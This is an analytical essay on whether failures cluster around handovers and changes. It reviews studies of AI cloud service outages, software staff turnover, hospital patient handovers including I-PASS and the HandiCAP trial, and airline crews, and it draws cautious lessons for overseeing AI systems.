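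Three studies assign causes to failures of generative AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) draw on Microsoft's internal records. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and cloud providers from status pages, post-mortems and news reports.

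| Study | Incidents | Period | Share tied to changes | Basis for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of post-mortems | 2010–2017 | 68% | Trigger entered on a standard form |
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services | June 2020–February 2024 | No such category; rollback resolved 15% | Researchers' choice of the most prominent cause |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft AI platform | April–June 2025 | 1% during rollouts; about 19% on a broad reading | Engineers' choice of the first cause in the incident summary |
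| Wu | 709 disruptions at 17 AI developers | January 2025–October 2026 | 20% of those with a stated cause | Mostly the developers' public explanations |

Much of the spread, from 1% to 68%, probably comes from how studies label incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute 60% of their incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, mostly because it timed out or ran out of resources. They attribute only two incidents to rollouts, which they list within a small class of operational failures. But about eight other incidents involved misconfigured deployment templates, and about 20 involved wrong or missing headers, the metadata sent with each request. Together these make up about 30 of the 156 incidents, or 19%, though nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many of the settings were new. Under the labelling rule, if an update makes a model run out of memory and the summary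 opens with the memory error, the incident counts as an engine failure.

Chen and colleagues attribute incidents to infrastructure (27%), configuration (25%), code bugs (22%), customers' mistakes (14%) and operators' errors (13%). Any of these could follow a change, so their figures on repairs are a better guide to how many incidents changes triggered. Engineers ended 15.2% of incidents by rolling back software or settings. They can only roll back something that has changed, so changes probably triggered at least about that share. The true share is likely higher, since engineers can also deal with a bad change by fixing it or switching off a feature.

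In Wu's registry, changes are the second most common cause of disruptions, behind faults at upstream cloud providers (27%) and just ahead of overload (19%). However, 95% of the status reports gave no root cause. If the same was true of the 709 disruptions, the breakdown rests on about 35 incidents, and changes caused seven of them. Companies also choose which failures to explain. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found post-mortems for only 6% of incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. Anthropic had published two post-mortems for its 141 reports.

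Outages could still cluster strongly around changes if changes caused only 20% of them. If changes cause 20 of 100 outages, the other 80 are spread evenly over time, and the change windows cover a tenth of the time, outages are 3.5 times as frequent inside the windows as outside. None of the three AI studies reports how much of the time the windows cover.

The timing of outages gives only weak evidence about their missing causes. OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and all three companies had most incidents between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Engineers tend to release software during working hours, but customers also use the services most then, so either could explain the pattern. Character.AI, which people use mainly for leisure, did not have the same weekday pattern. This slightly favours heavy use as the explanation, although the company had only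 36 reports.

### Departures, arrivals and defects

Outage studies start from a failure and look back for a change. Studies of staffing and software quality instead measure who worked on each part of a program, then test whether some parts turned out worse. The staffing studies are closer to the handovers between teams that matter for AI oversight.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili (2008) studied more than 3,000 of the compiled files that make up Windows Vista. For each file they calculated eight organisational measures, such as how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had since left Microsoft, and how widely the work was spread across the company. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict which files would be prone to failure after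 release. About 86% of the files the model flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged about 84% of all failure-prone files. The corresponding figures for a model based on how much of the code had been rewritten were about 79% and 80%.

The organisational measures therefore predicted failures somewhat better than the amount of change did, which is a reason not to focus only on releases. But the scores are for all eight measures combined, so they do not isolate the effect of departures. That effect is also hard to separate from the number of engineers, because a file that many engineers have worked on will usually have more former engineers. The study compares files within one product, so it cannot show whether failures rose after people left.

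Audris Mockus (2010) addressed timing more directly in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects*. Mockus modelled the probability of customer-reported defects in a large commercial project, controlling for features of the code, the changes to it and the developers. Quality was lower close to an organisational change, and recent departures were associated with a higher probability of defects. This is probably the closest software research has come to testing whether failures cluster around handovers. However, the study covers a single project, and companies often reorganise teams whose products are already in trouble, so the reorganisation may not have caused the defects.

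Open-source projects, where many contributors are volunteers, seem to differ from industry in how turnover relates to code quality. Foucault and colleagues (2015) compared turnover in each part of the code of five such projects with that part's quality, using Spearman correlations, which measure how far two rankings agree. Parts with more activity by newcomers to the project had lower quality. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, contrast this with research in industry, where leavers rather than newcomers hurt quality. One possible reason is that a company's developers depend on what particular colleagues know, while open-source newcomers often start with little supervision. Causation may also run in the other direction, because buggy code gives newcomers something to fix.

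The open-source result is not very secure. Hoess and colleagues repeated three influential studies, including this one, using four programs for extracting project histories. Only two of the three conclusions held with all four. *Free Open Source Communities Sustainability* (2024) found no effect of turnover on defect density, although higher turnover was associated with worse scores on several measures of code size and complexity. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025) compared graduated and retired projects from the Apache Software Foundation's incubator and found that the link between turnover and code quality varied with the group and the measure. Its explanation is that established working practices reduce the effect of losing people.

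The commercial findings are probably the better guide for AI, since companies run most of the large services. But code defects are faults in the product, and none of these studies measured whether the people who remained were slower to notice them.

### Small changes or fewer changes

Many reliability engineers believe that making fewer changes is the wrong way to prevent outages, even if changes cause them. In Stolarsky and Woo's *97 Things Every SRE Should Know* (2020), Michelle Brush argues that teams which respond to an outage by slowing down make further breakage more likely.

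*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes how Google engineers deleted a field from a payments database in March 2022 after removing every use of it from the code. One part of the system was released so rarely that its live version still used the field. Customers could not complete payments, and the makers of the game Pokémon GO had to postpone an event. Walcer and colleagues conclude that long gaps between releases make it hard to work out whether any one change is safe. This is plausible, but they offer one case and no rates.

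Whether smaller releases are safer depends on where the risk comes from. If each change carries an independent risk, dividing a large release into ten parts doesn't reduce the expected number of failures. Small releases help if changes interfere with one another, because a large release contains many more pairs that can clash. But releasing more often adds risk if the release process can cause failures. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a small study of incident response, includes a deployment that failed halfway and left an application partly installed, much as happened at Knight Capital.

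With N changes a year in releases of k changes each, a simple model is:

expected failures = N × (f ÷ k + c + i × (k − 1) ÷ 2)

Here f is the risk from each release itself, c is the risk from each change, and i is the risk that any two changes in the same release clash. The table uses invented values of 120 changes a year, 1% for c and 0.1% for i.

| Changes per release | Releases a year | Expected failures if f is 1% | Expected failures if f is 5% |
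|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 120 | 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

In both columns, a single annual release is the worst choice, as advocates of small changes would expect, but releasing every change separately is not the best. The best release size is larger when each release is riskier. With AI systems, even a small improvement to a model may require the company to recheck its monitors. If staff sometimes skip that work or get it wrong, the resulting risk is part of f, and frequent updates increase the total.

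The available data come mostly from surveys. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals about their teams, has usually found that teams that release more often also report fewer failed changes. In its 2024 report, however, the second-fastest group reported that about 20% of its changes failed, compared with about 10% for the next slower group. Such surveys also cannot separate the effect of frequent releases from the effects of good tests and experienced staff, which make frequent releases possible.

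*Testing for Reliability*, another chapter of Google's 2016 book, warns that a team making too many changes too quickly may no longer be able to predict that its service will be reliable enough. It suggests pausing while new monitoring data accumulate. The two views are compatible if teams keep changes small but wait long enough between them to learn how each one behaves. A change that crashes a server may be noticed within minutes, but one that makes a model's medical advice slightly worse may take weeks of observation to detect.

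Restricting releases can also reduce the number of changes a company records without reducing the number it makes. According to the *Introduction*, when operations staff impose reviews on launches, developers start having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates".

### How people found the failures

Most of this research concerns what broke. The best evidence on monitoring comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison of Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services. Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automated alerts were false 11.0% of the time for AI services and 3.8% of the time for the other services. AI incidents took about 70% longer on average to bring under control.

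Chen and colleagues partly blame monitors that Microsoft had adapted from other kinds of service and that did not yet fully suit AI. This resembles Leveson's asynchronous evolution, in which a system changes and its controls lag behind. But nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so their newness may explain much of the gap. The comparison is also between types of service, so it does not show that monitoring gets worse when a company replaces one model version with another.

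A few failures in the same study are more relevant to AI safety than an ordinary outage. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service kept running but produced bad output, and it was often users who noticed. These include the 3.8% of incidents in which a content filter malfunctioned, either letting harmful material through or blocking harmless requests. Wu's 709 disruptions, by contrast, are interruptions to developers' services lasting between one and 24 hours, so they would not normally include a chatbot that stays online while giving dangerous advice.

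Automated alerts caught 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. Their categories of cause include misconfigured alerts and missing monitoring data, but they assign each incident only one. If a server timed out and a broken alert then hid the problem for six hours, they would probably record the incident as a timeout, and the recorded cause would not show the oversight gap that prolonged it.

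*Myth* (2024) cites a study by Ferreira and colleagues of 174 open-source projects, in which those with higher turnover among core developers tended to fix bugs more slowly. Either lost knowledge or unclear responsibility could explain this, but slow, frustrating projects might also drive their developers away.

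## Hospital studies of patient handovers

Hospitals keep records on every patient, including those for whom nothing went wrong, so researchers can compare patients whose doctors changed with patients whose doctors stayed. In a few trials, researchers have also assigned handovers at random. This rules out most alternative explanations for a high rate ratio, because sicker patients and harder days end up about equally in both groups. The strongest of these studies find much less harm from handovers than people usually cite.

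### Where the 80% and two-thirds figures come from

Papers on medical handovers often open with the claim that poor handovers cause 80% of serious medical errors. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, helped to spread this claim with *Transitions of Care* (2012), although that paper said only that one study had "estimated" that 80% of serious errors involve miscommunication during a handover. It cites a 2005 article by Solet and colleagues about how doctors hand over patients. According to HealthDay's *Doc-to-Doc 'Hand-Offs' Impact Patient Safety* (2005), Richard Frankel, a co-author of that article, said that as many as 75% of treatment errors had "been estimated" to involve some breakdown in communication. Frankel was passing on an existing estimate that covered communication of every kind, so the article probably did not measure the share of errors that handovers cause.

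The Joint Commission used the 80% figure before 2012. An earlier press summary, KFF Health News' *Joint Commission*, also reports that the commission called the number an estimate. In *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011), Klaus Nether, who led the commission's work on handovers, says its database of sentinel events confirms the figure. A sentinel event is an unexpected death or serious injury, or the risk of one. But the database lists communication breakdowns as a leading cause, and these need not involve a handover. For example, a nurse may mishear a telephone order, or a doctor may forget to tell a patient to stop taking a drug.

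The claim about two thirds of sentinel events has the same problem. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Communication, Challenges and Opportunities During Handoffs* traces it to hospitals' own analyses of events from 1994 to 2004, which attributed about two thirds of them to communication failures. In 2024, Huber and colleagues repeat the two figures but describe ineffective handovers as "responsible" for both. *Patient Safety and Hand-off Communication*, from ASCLS, an American society for laboratory staff, omits the word "serious" and attributes 80% of all errors in healthcare to miscommunication during transfers.

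ASCLS also reports that communication problems accounted for 70% of events in 2005 and that half of the events happened during handovers. AHRQ PSNet's *Signout Fallout* reports that almost half of sentinel events in 2016 involved handover failures, citing a written message to its authors. Shares of this size are plausible, but hospitals choose many of the events they report, and the people who assign the causes already know how each case ended.

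Reviews of published studies give lower numbers. *Impacts of Communication Type and Quality on Patient Safety Incidents* (Keshtkar, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46 studies. In the typical study, poor communication contributed to 24% of safety incidents. In studies that looked for incidents with no other identified cause, it accounted for 13%. Poor communication among clinical staff, the category that contains most handovers, contributed to about 22%. The studies varied enormously, and the weakest reported roughly twice the share that the soundest did. None compared good communication with bad. A review by Clapper and Ching, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to* (2019), found that communication errors were common in only 3 of 42 studies of medical error.

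Legal claims provide similar evidence. Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022) describes a random sample of US malpractice claims from 2001 to 2011, in which 49% involved a communication failure. In 47% of those, or about 23% of all the claims, the failure was between staff, and only some of these failures would have occurred during handovers.

Even a correct share would not show that errors cluster around handovers. The Joint Commission (2017) repeats an estimate that a typical teaching hospital has more than 4,000 handovers a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year. Such a hospital has no period without handovers to use for comparison, so researchers need to compare patients who had a particular kind of handover with patients who did not.

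### Anaesthesia handovers, observed and randomised

Most surgical patients keep the same anaesthetist throughout an operation, but sometimes the anaesthetist goes home and a colleague takes over until the end. In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes Among Patients Undergoing Major Surgery*, Jones, Cherry and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups using health records from Ontario, Canada, and found substantially worse outcomes after a complete handover. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) then ran HandiCAP, a trial at 12 German centres that randomly assigned patients to have a handover or keep their anaesthetist. They found no increase in harm from handovers.

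| | Jones and colleagues | Meersch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Comparison of existing records, 2009–2015 | Randomised trial, 2019–2021 |
| Patients | 313,066 adults having major surgery; 5,941 had a complete handover | 1,817 adults with serious existing illness having major surgery |
| Outcome within 30 days | Death, readmission or major complication | Death, readmission or serious complication |
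| Rate with a handover | 44% | 30% |
| Rate without a handover | 29% | 33% |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 6.8 percentage points higher after adjustment (4.5 to 9.1) | 2.5 percentage points lower (6.8 lower to 1.9 higher) |

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the results. HandiCAP's interval includes a small harm, up to about two extra bad outcomes per 100 patients, but not one as large as that estimated from the Ontario records.

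The most likely reason for the gap is that the Ontario patients who had handovers already differed from those who did not. An operation that runs into the evening is more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift, and operations often run long because something has gone wrong. In those cases, the complication leads to the handover, which is reverse causation. Jones and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between the patients, which cut the gap from 15 percentage points to 6.8. These differences explained more than half of the original gap, so unrecorded ones could plausibly explain much of the rest.

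The handovers may also have differed between the two studies. Staff in the trial knew that a handover was coming and that researchers were studying it, so they may have taken more care than an anaesthetist in Ontario leaving late on a busy evening. Hospitals in the two countries also staff their operating theatres differently. Fatigue could matter, because a patient who avoids a handover keeps an anaesthetist who has been working for longer. HandiCAP measured the combined effect of losing one doctor's knowledge and gaining a fresher doctor. It is good evidence that a planned handover between anaesthetists is about as safe as continuing without one, but weaker evidence on the safety of hurried handovers.

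If Jones and colleagues were right and the handover caused the whole 6.8-percentage-point difference, about 400 extra patients among the 5,941 would have had a bad outcome because of it. That is less than half of one per cent of the roughly 92,000 patients in the whole study who had a bad outcome. Complications and readmissions are not the same as medical errors, and surgical patients go through many other handovers during a stay. Still, a handover can be quite dangerous for the patient who has one and yet add little to the total, so the share of failures due to handovers does not show how dangerous each one is.

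### New teams, new doctors and new record systems

A change of anaesthetist lasts for one operation. Trainee doctors on hospital wards move between departments every few weeks, leaving their patients with a team that has never met them. This rotation more closely resembles the reorganisation of a company's safety team, because the people who knew the case have moved on to other work.

*Association Between End-of-Rotation Resident Transition in Care and Mortality Among Hospitalized Patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) examined 230,701 discharges from ten US veterans' hospitals. Patients counted as exposed if their doctors rotated during their stay and they left or died within the next seven days. When only the first-year doctor had changed, 3.5% of exposed patients died in hospital, compared with 2.0% of unexposed patients. After adjustment, the odds of death were 12% higher (95%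 confidence interval 3% to 21%). When both the first-year doctor and the more senior trainee had changed, the odds were 18% higher (6% to 33%). When only the senior trainee had changed, there was no clear difference.

The adjustment matters a lot because longer stays are more likely to include a rotation. If doctors rotate every 30 days, a two-day stay has about a 7% chance of spanning a rotation, and a 15-day stay about a 50% chance. Patients who stay 15 days are also usually sicker. Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay, but they found no significant difference in mortality in alternative analyses that used different comparison groups. The study gives some reason to worry about rotations, especially when a whole team leaves at once, but it doesn't establish that they cause deaths.

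In the United States, new doctors start work each July, and many existing trainees move up to more responsible posts on the same date, so hospitals lose experience and gain beginners at once. Young, Ranji and colleagues (2011) reviewed 39 studies of this changeover and found that the larger and better designed ones more often reported higher mortality. In *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) reviewed 113 studies. About four in five found no effect, and the combined results showed no difference in deaths.

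An average effect of zero can hide harm to the patients with the least margin for error. Jena, Sun and Romley (2013) studied heart attack patients. Among the quarter at highest risk, 22.7% of those admitted to major teaching hospitals in July died, compared with 18.8% in May. There was no such rise at other hospitals, which had few new doctors, or among lower-risk patients at the teaching hospitals. The comparison with other hospitals makes a seasonal rise in heart attack deaths an unlikely explanation. However, many other studies found no effect, and researchers who test enough subgroups will find an effect in some of them. In AI oversight, a new team might similarly handle routine alerts well but fail on the rare serious one.

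Harm can also follow when hospitals replace their software, as with the lost orders at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Spokane. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016), in *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record system*, followed 17 US hospitals for 90 days before and after a new system went live. The study compared these hospitals with 399 others in the same regions that made no such change, to account for seasons and general trends. Deaths, readmissions and recorded safety events did not rise significantly relative to the other hospitals.

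This is probably the nearest hospital equivalent to measuring failures during the transition after a technical change, and the result is reassuring. But the outcome measures were coarse. They could miss minor harm, and a delayed referral may cause harm long after 90 days. Hospitals also tend to bring in extra staff when they switch systems. If they did so here, the study measured the safety of a switch with extra staff rather than the effect of the switch alone.

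### Longer shifts or more handovers

Hospitals can have fewer handovers if doctors work longer shifts, but tired doctors make mistakes. Two large American trials tested this trade-off by randomly assigning whole training programmes to different rules. Both groups kept the limit of 80 working hours a week, but programmes with flexible rules could ignore the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts, so their doctors could stay with a patient for longer.

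The FIRST trial (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2016) covered 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients. Under the flexible rules, 32% of trainees said they had handed over a patient in the middle of an active problem, compared with 46% under the standard rules. Having fewer of these handovers made no measurable difference to patients, as death or a serious complication followed 9.1% of operations under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones.

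iCOMPARE did the same in 63 internal medicine programmes. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019) found that deaths within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided beforehand that flexible rules would count as no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. They could, narrowly, since the upper limit was 0.93 points.

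These results may mean that handovers and long shifts are both minor risks in hospitals with experienced supervisors, or that both are real risks that roughly cancel out. The trials cannot show which explanation is right, because every change in shift length affected both fatigue and handovers.

In a later trial, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) had six paediatric intensive care units alternate between schedules with and without shifts of 24 hours or more. Trainees made more serious errors on the shorter shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days against 79. But they also had more patients each on those shifts, nearly nine instead of fewer than seven, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers allowed for workload. An AI company that shortens its on-call shifts without hiring anyone could run into the same problem, and someone who only counted incidents would then blame the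 extra handovers.

### I-PASS, step by step

Handovers that cannot be avoided can perhaps be done better. The best-studied method is I-PASS, whose name is an acronym for its five steps. Amy Starmer and colleagues developed it in the United States from 2011.

- **Illness severity.** The doctor begins by saying whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", someone who might get worse. This patient is a watcher. The night doctor, who may be covering dozens of people, now knows to listen closely.
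- **Patient summary.** The doctor explains why she came in, what has happened since, what the team thinks is wrong and what the plan is.
- **Action list.** These are the jobs for the night, such as measuring her oxygen again at ten o'clock and checking whether the laboratory has identified the bacterium.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning.** The doctor says what might go wrong and what to do about it: if her oxygen falls below a given level, call intensive care.
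- **Synthesis by receiver.** The night doctor repeats the main points in her own words and asks questions, and the day doctor corrects anything she has misunderstood.

Without training, doctors seem to do little in a handover beyond summarizing the patient's case. In the Geneva simulation by Huber and colleagues, the patient summary made up 73% of what doctors passed on. Only one of the thirty doctors opened with the severity of the illness for more than one patient, and more than half of the handovers contained no contingency plan. When receiving handovers, all the doctors asked questions, but only one repeated back what she had heard, and only for one patient.

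People who give a handover tend to think it went better than it did. *Improving Transitions of Care* (2014), from the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, describes a project at ten hospitals in which receivers judged 37% of handovers unsuccessful and senders only 21%. Some of that difference may arise because receivers want complete information, while senders want to reach someone quickly. Whatever the cause, a manager who asks only the departing team how the handover went will get too favourable an answer.

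In the 2014 study that made I-PASS famous, Starmer and colleagues introduced it in nine paediatric training programmes and compared 5,516 admissions before with 5,224 afterwards. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a government review of the evidence from AHRQ, reports that medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients that better care would have avoided, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

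The study had no randomised comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of I-PASS from other improvements at those hospitals over the same period. Three sites had no significant reduction in errors, and errors rose at one site. Rates of falls, medication errors, procedural errors and hospital infections did not change. Besides adopting the five steps, the hospitals gave staff a two-hour workshop and a role-playing session, had senior doctors watch handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to change attitudes. The study therefore does not show how well the five steps work on their own.

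A rough check suggests that better handovers did not produce the whole 30% fall. If they had, at least 30% of preventable harm must have depended on handovers. Yet Keshtkar and colleagues found that poor communication of every kind among clinical staff contributed to about 22% of incidents in the typical study. The comparison is imprecise because the settings differ and investigators may overlook the role of poor handovers. But some of the improvement could easily have come from the teamwork training or from changes unrelated to the programme.

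### Better handovers without better outcomes

Later studies have mostly found that I-PASS improves what doctors say and write. They have had more trouble showing that patients benefit.

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted the I-PASS handover method for surgeons at two large trauma centres. After 18 months, written handovers were better on eight of nine measures. Readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium had not changed significantly among the roughly 2,000 patients whose records they compared.

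That result is weaker evidence against I-PASS than it looks. If a complication normally affects 5% of patients and better handovers cut that rate by 30%, to 3.5%, a standard test with about 1,000 patients in each period would detect the improvement only about 38% of the time. Many complications also have little to do with what one doctor tells another. Stenquist and colleagues could not afford the method of the 2014 study, in which research nurses searched patients' records for errors every day. They also checked whether the written handovers contained each item, but not whether the items were correct.

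Two trials of I-PASS used random assignment, both in intensive care. They were stepped-wedge trials, in which every unit eventually adopts the new method but in random order, so units that have switched can be compared with units still waiting. Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018) ran one in the United States and found that clinicians felt better prepared for their shifts. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2021) ran the other in children's units in Argentina. According to AHRQ, neither found a significant effect on patients' clinical outcomes, although many of those outcomes, such as length of stay, respond only weakly to handovers.

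AHRQ also describes a German trial of a different checklist on tablet computers, covering 1,038 admissions to seven intensive care wards. During the control periods, doctors used the same tablets with a checklist on topics such as vaccination and insurance, so that the novelty of the device would affect both groups. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients in the handover checklist group had better organ-function scores in their first 24 hours, which may be a real early benefit or a chance result among several comparisons.

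The largest later study of I-PASS appears to contradict these results. AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022), a notice from an association of nursing leaders, reports that handover-related adverse events fell by 47% across 32 hospitals. The figure comes from doctors' own reports in a survey. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) gives the rates as 1.7 events per doctor per year before I-PASS and 0.9 after, with 59% of doctors responding. Doctors who have just had months of handover training may well be less inclined to blame a handover when something goes wrong, which would lower the count even if patients were no safer.

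In the best recent review of the subject, McCarthy and colleagues searched for studies of 12 handover methods and found enough evidence to judge two. They express moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm, and low certainty for SBAR, an older format whose letters stand for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. According to the companion AHRQ report, by largely the same team, the study designs alone would have justified only low certainty for I-PASS. The reviewers raised the rating to moderate partly because the method has a convincing rationale and similar practices work in fields such as air travel. They also acknowledge that nearly all the evidence of clinical benefit comes from the people who developed I-PASS.

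A hospital deciding now whether to use I-PASS can reasonably accept that judgement, because I-PASS takes little time and is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the judgement is a poor basis for estimating how much harm handovers cause, because an upgrade based on a good rationale partly assumes the answer.

Staff also have to keep using the method. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which experienced doctors said they were satisfied with handovers but used the written form only 45% of the time, and stopped using it when the project ended. The form required an entry for every patient, however well, and day doctors suspected that nobody read it at night. Many preferred to send a chat message about the few patients who worried them. This was a failure of a reduced version of I-PASS, because the hospital had introduced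 the form without the rest of the programme.

Supervision can produce much higher compliance. *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture* (Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of observed handovers with all five steps rose from 62% to 100% in ten months at a children's hospital. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Khartoum, reports that receivers repeated the information back in 96% of handovers after training, up from 67%. In both studies an observer stood beside the doctors, and neither study measured harm to patients. An AI company that audits its handover forms would likewise learn whether people fill them in, but little about whether they catch more failures.

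### How far patient handovers resemble AI handovers

The hospital evidence applies best when an AI system stays the same and the people monitoring it change. A new on-call engineer, like a night doctor, needs to know what is already wrong, what to do next and what would count as an emergency. There is no obvious reason why engineers should be better than doctors at guessing what a colleague has understood, so having the receiver repeat the main points back should help in both settings, though nobody seems to have tested its effect on AI failures.

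It applies much less well to a new model version, because some of what the staff knew about the old one is no longer true. Barnett and colleagues' study of new record systems is a closer match, but record systems do not give advice of their own.

Patient handovers are also frequent, short and between people with the same training. Doctors do several a day and can telephone each other afterwards. The day team is usually back within hours and will examine the patient again, so an omission is often caught soon. By contrast, an AI company may replace its main model a few times a year and reorganise a safety team even less often. Staff get little practice, and the departing experts may have joined a competitor. Some handovers are from a developer to a customer who has never seen the system's internal tests, or from a human reviewer to an automated filter, which leaves nobody on the receiving side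 to ask what the reviewer meant. HandiCAP found that handovers did no measurable harm when trained anaesthetists replaced other trained anaesthetists, which should not reassure anyone about these AI handovers.

Rarity also makes the question harder to study. Starmer and colleagues reported that preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, and a study needs about 3,100 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. A hospital can collect those in months. An AI company handles far more requests than that every hour, but a million requests after one model replacement are evidence about only that replacement, and the next might go quite differently.

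Companies could partly get around this by borrowing the stepped-wedge design. A developer that has to move hundreds of business customers to a new model could switch them in random order and compare failures among customers who have switched with failures among those still waiting. That would separate the effect of switching from the effects of a busy month or heavy press coverage. Without such a comparison, a rise in failures after an AI handover is the same kind of evidence as the Ontario records, which suggested a large harm that the randomised trial did not find.

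## Studies of new crews, new leaders and new owners

Most of the hospital studies concern one clinician taking over from another. An organisation can also form a team of people who have never worked together, or get a new leader or owner while most of its staff stay. Researchers have studied such changes at airlines, chemical plants, nursing homes and companies bought by investors. A few of these studies also measured how much ordinary operating time falls just after a change, which is needed to calculate a rate ratio.

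### Crews on their first flight together

An airline captain and first officer usually take turns flying. The one not flying monitors the other, reading out checklists and challenging mistakes. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors had played a part. Fewer than half had records of how long the two pilots had been flying together. Among those that did, 7 of 16 accidents (44%) happened on the pair's first flight together, and 11 of 15 (73%) on their first day.

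The NTSB then estimated how common first flights are, using the average number of flights that pairs of pilots made together at four airlines in one month of 1993. If pairs stay together for 20 flights, about one flight in 20 is a first flight. The estimates ranged from 2.8% to 10.5% of all flights, depending on the airline. The accident rate on first flights was therefore about 7 times the rate on later flights if the true share was 10.5%, and about 27 times if it was 2.8%.

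The missing records are the main weakness. If the pilots had flown together before in all 21 accidents without a record, first flights would account for 7 of 37 accidents, and the ratio would be between 2 and 8. The first-day result is less robust, because on the same assumption first days would account for 30% of accidents, the same as their share of all days at one of the two airlines with data. The four airlines may also have differed from those that had the accidents.

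In the same review, the NTSB drew no conclusion about first officers' experience, although 17 of 32 were in their first year in that job at their airline. When it compared the accident group with 1,649 first officers flying on an ordinary day in 1993, the group had less experience than those at one major airline and about as much as those at another. The first-flight result is stronger because none of the four airlines had a rate anywhere near 44%.

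In a 1986 NASA flight simulator experiment, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. All the crews flew the same scenario, so bad weather or a difficult route cannot explain the difference.

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, so the first officer, the junior pilot, was usually monitoring. Captains often take the controls in poor weather, but they were also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents where the NTSB found no such reason for the captain to fly. One would expect about half. First officers may have hesitated to challenge a superior, or they may not have noticed the errors. A new AI safety reviewer who has to overrule a senior manager could also hesitate. Apart from that, the crew studies apply best to small groups who have to react quickly together, such as engineers who have never met and are dealing with an outage.

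### Controllers in their first ten minutes

Air traffic controllers in the United States work at a radar position for about 55 minutes on average, then brief the colleague who takes over. For decades, they made more errors in the first ten minutes than in any later ten-minute period. An error means letting aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly tried to improve the briefing, but the pattern stayed the same.

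Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, examined 1,965 air traffic control errors from 2001 to 2004. Investigators had blamed the handover briefing for 455 of them. Only 21% of those 455 came in the first ten minutes after the handover, and they were spread over time much like errors in general. Just 37 reports gave any detail about what had gone wrong with the briefing. About half of these 37 errors came in the first ten minutes. Among those early errors, the incoming controller failed to use information from the briefing in nine cases, and the outgoing controller left something out in five. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a newcomer can fail to take in a complete briefing.

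The early peak in errors was hard to interpret because many turns at a radar position end before the sixtieth minute, so more controllers are at work and able to make errors in the first ten minutes than later. Researchers could not correct for this because labour agreements kept the records of uneventful work from them. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, obtained the missing records for six control centres in 2006. The data covered about 1.4 million turns and 290 errors.

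| Minutes since taking over | Errors | Controllers still at the position | Errors per 100,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 50–60 | 24 | 681,312 | 3.5 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |
| 80–90 | 6 | 257,452 | 2.3 |

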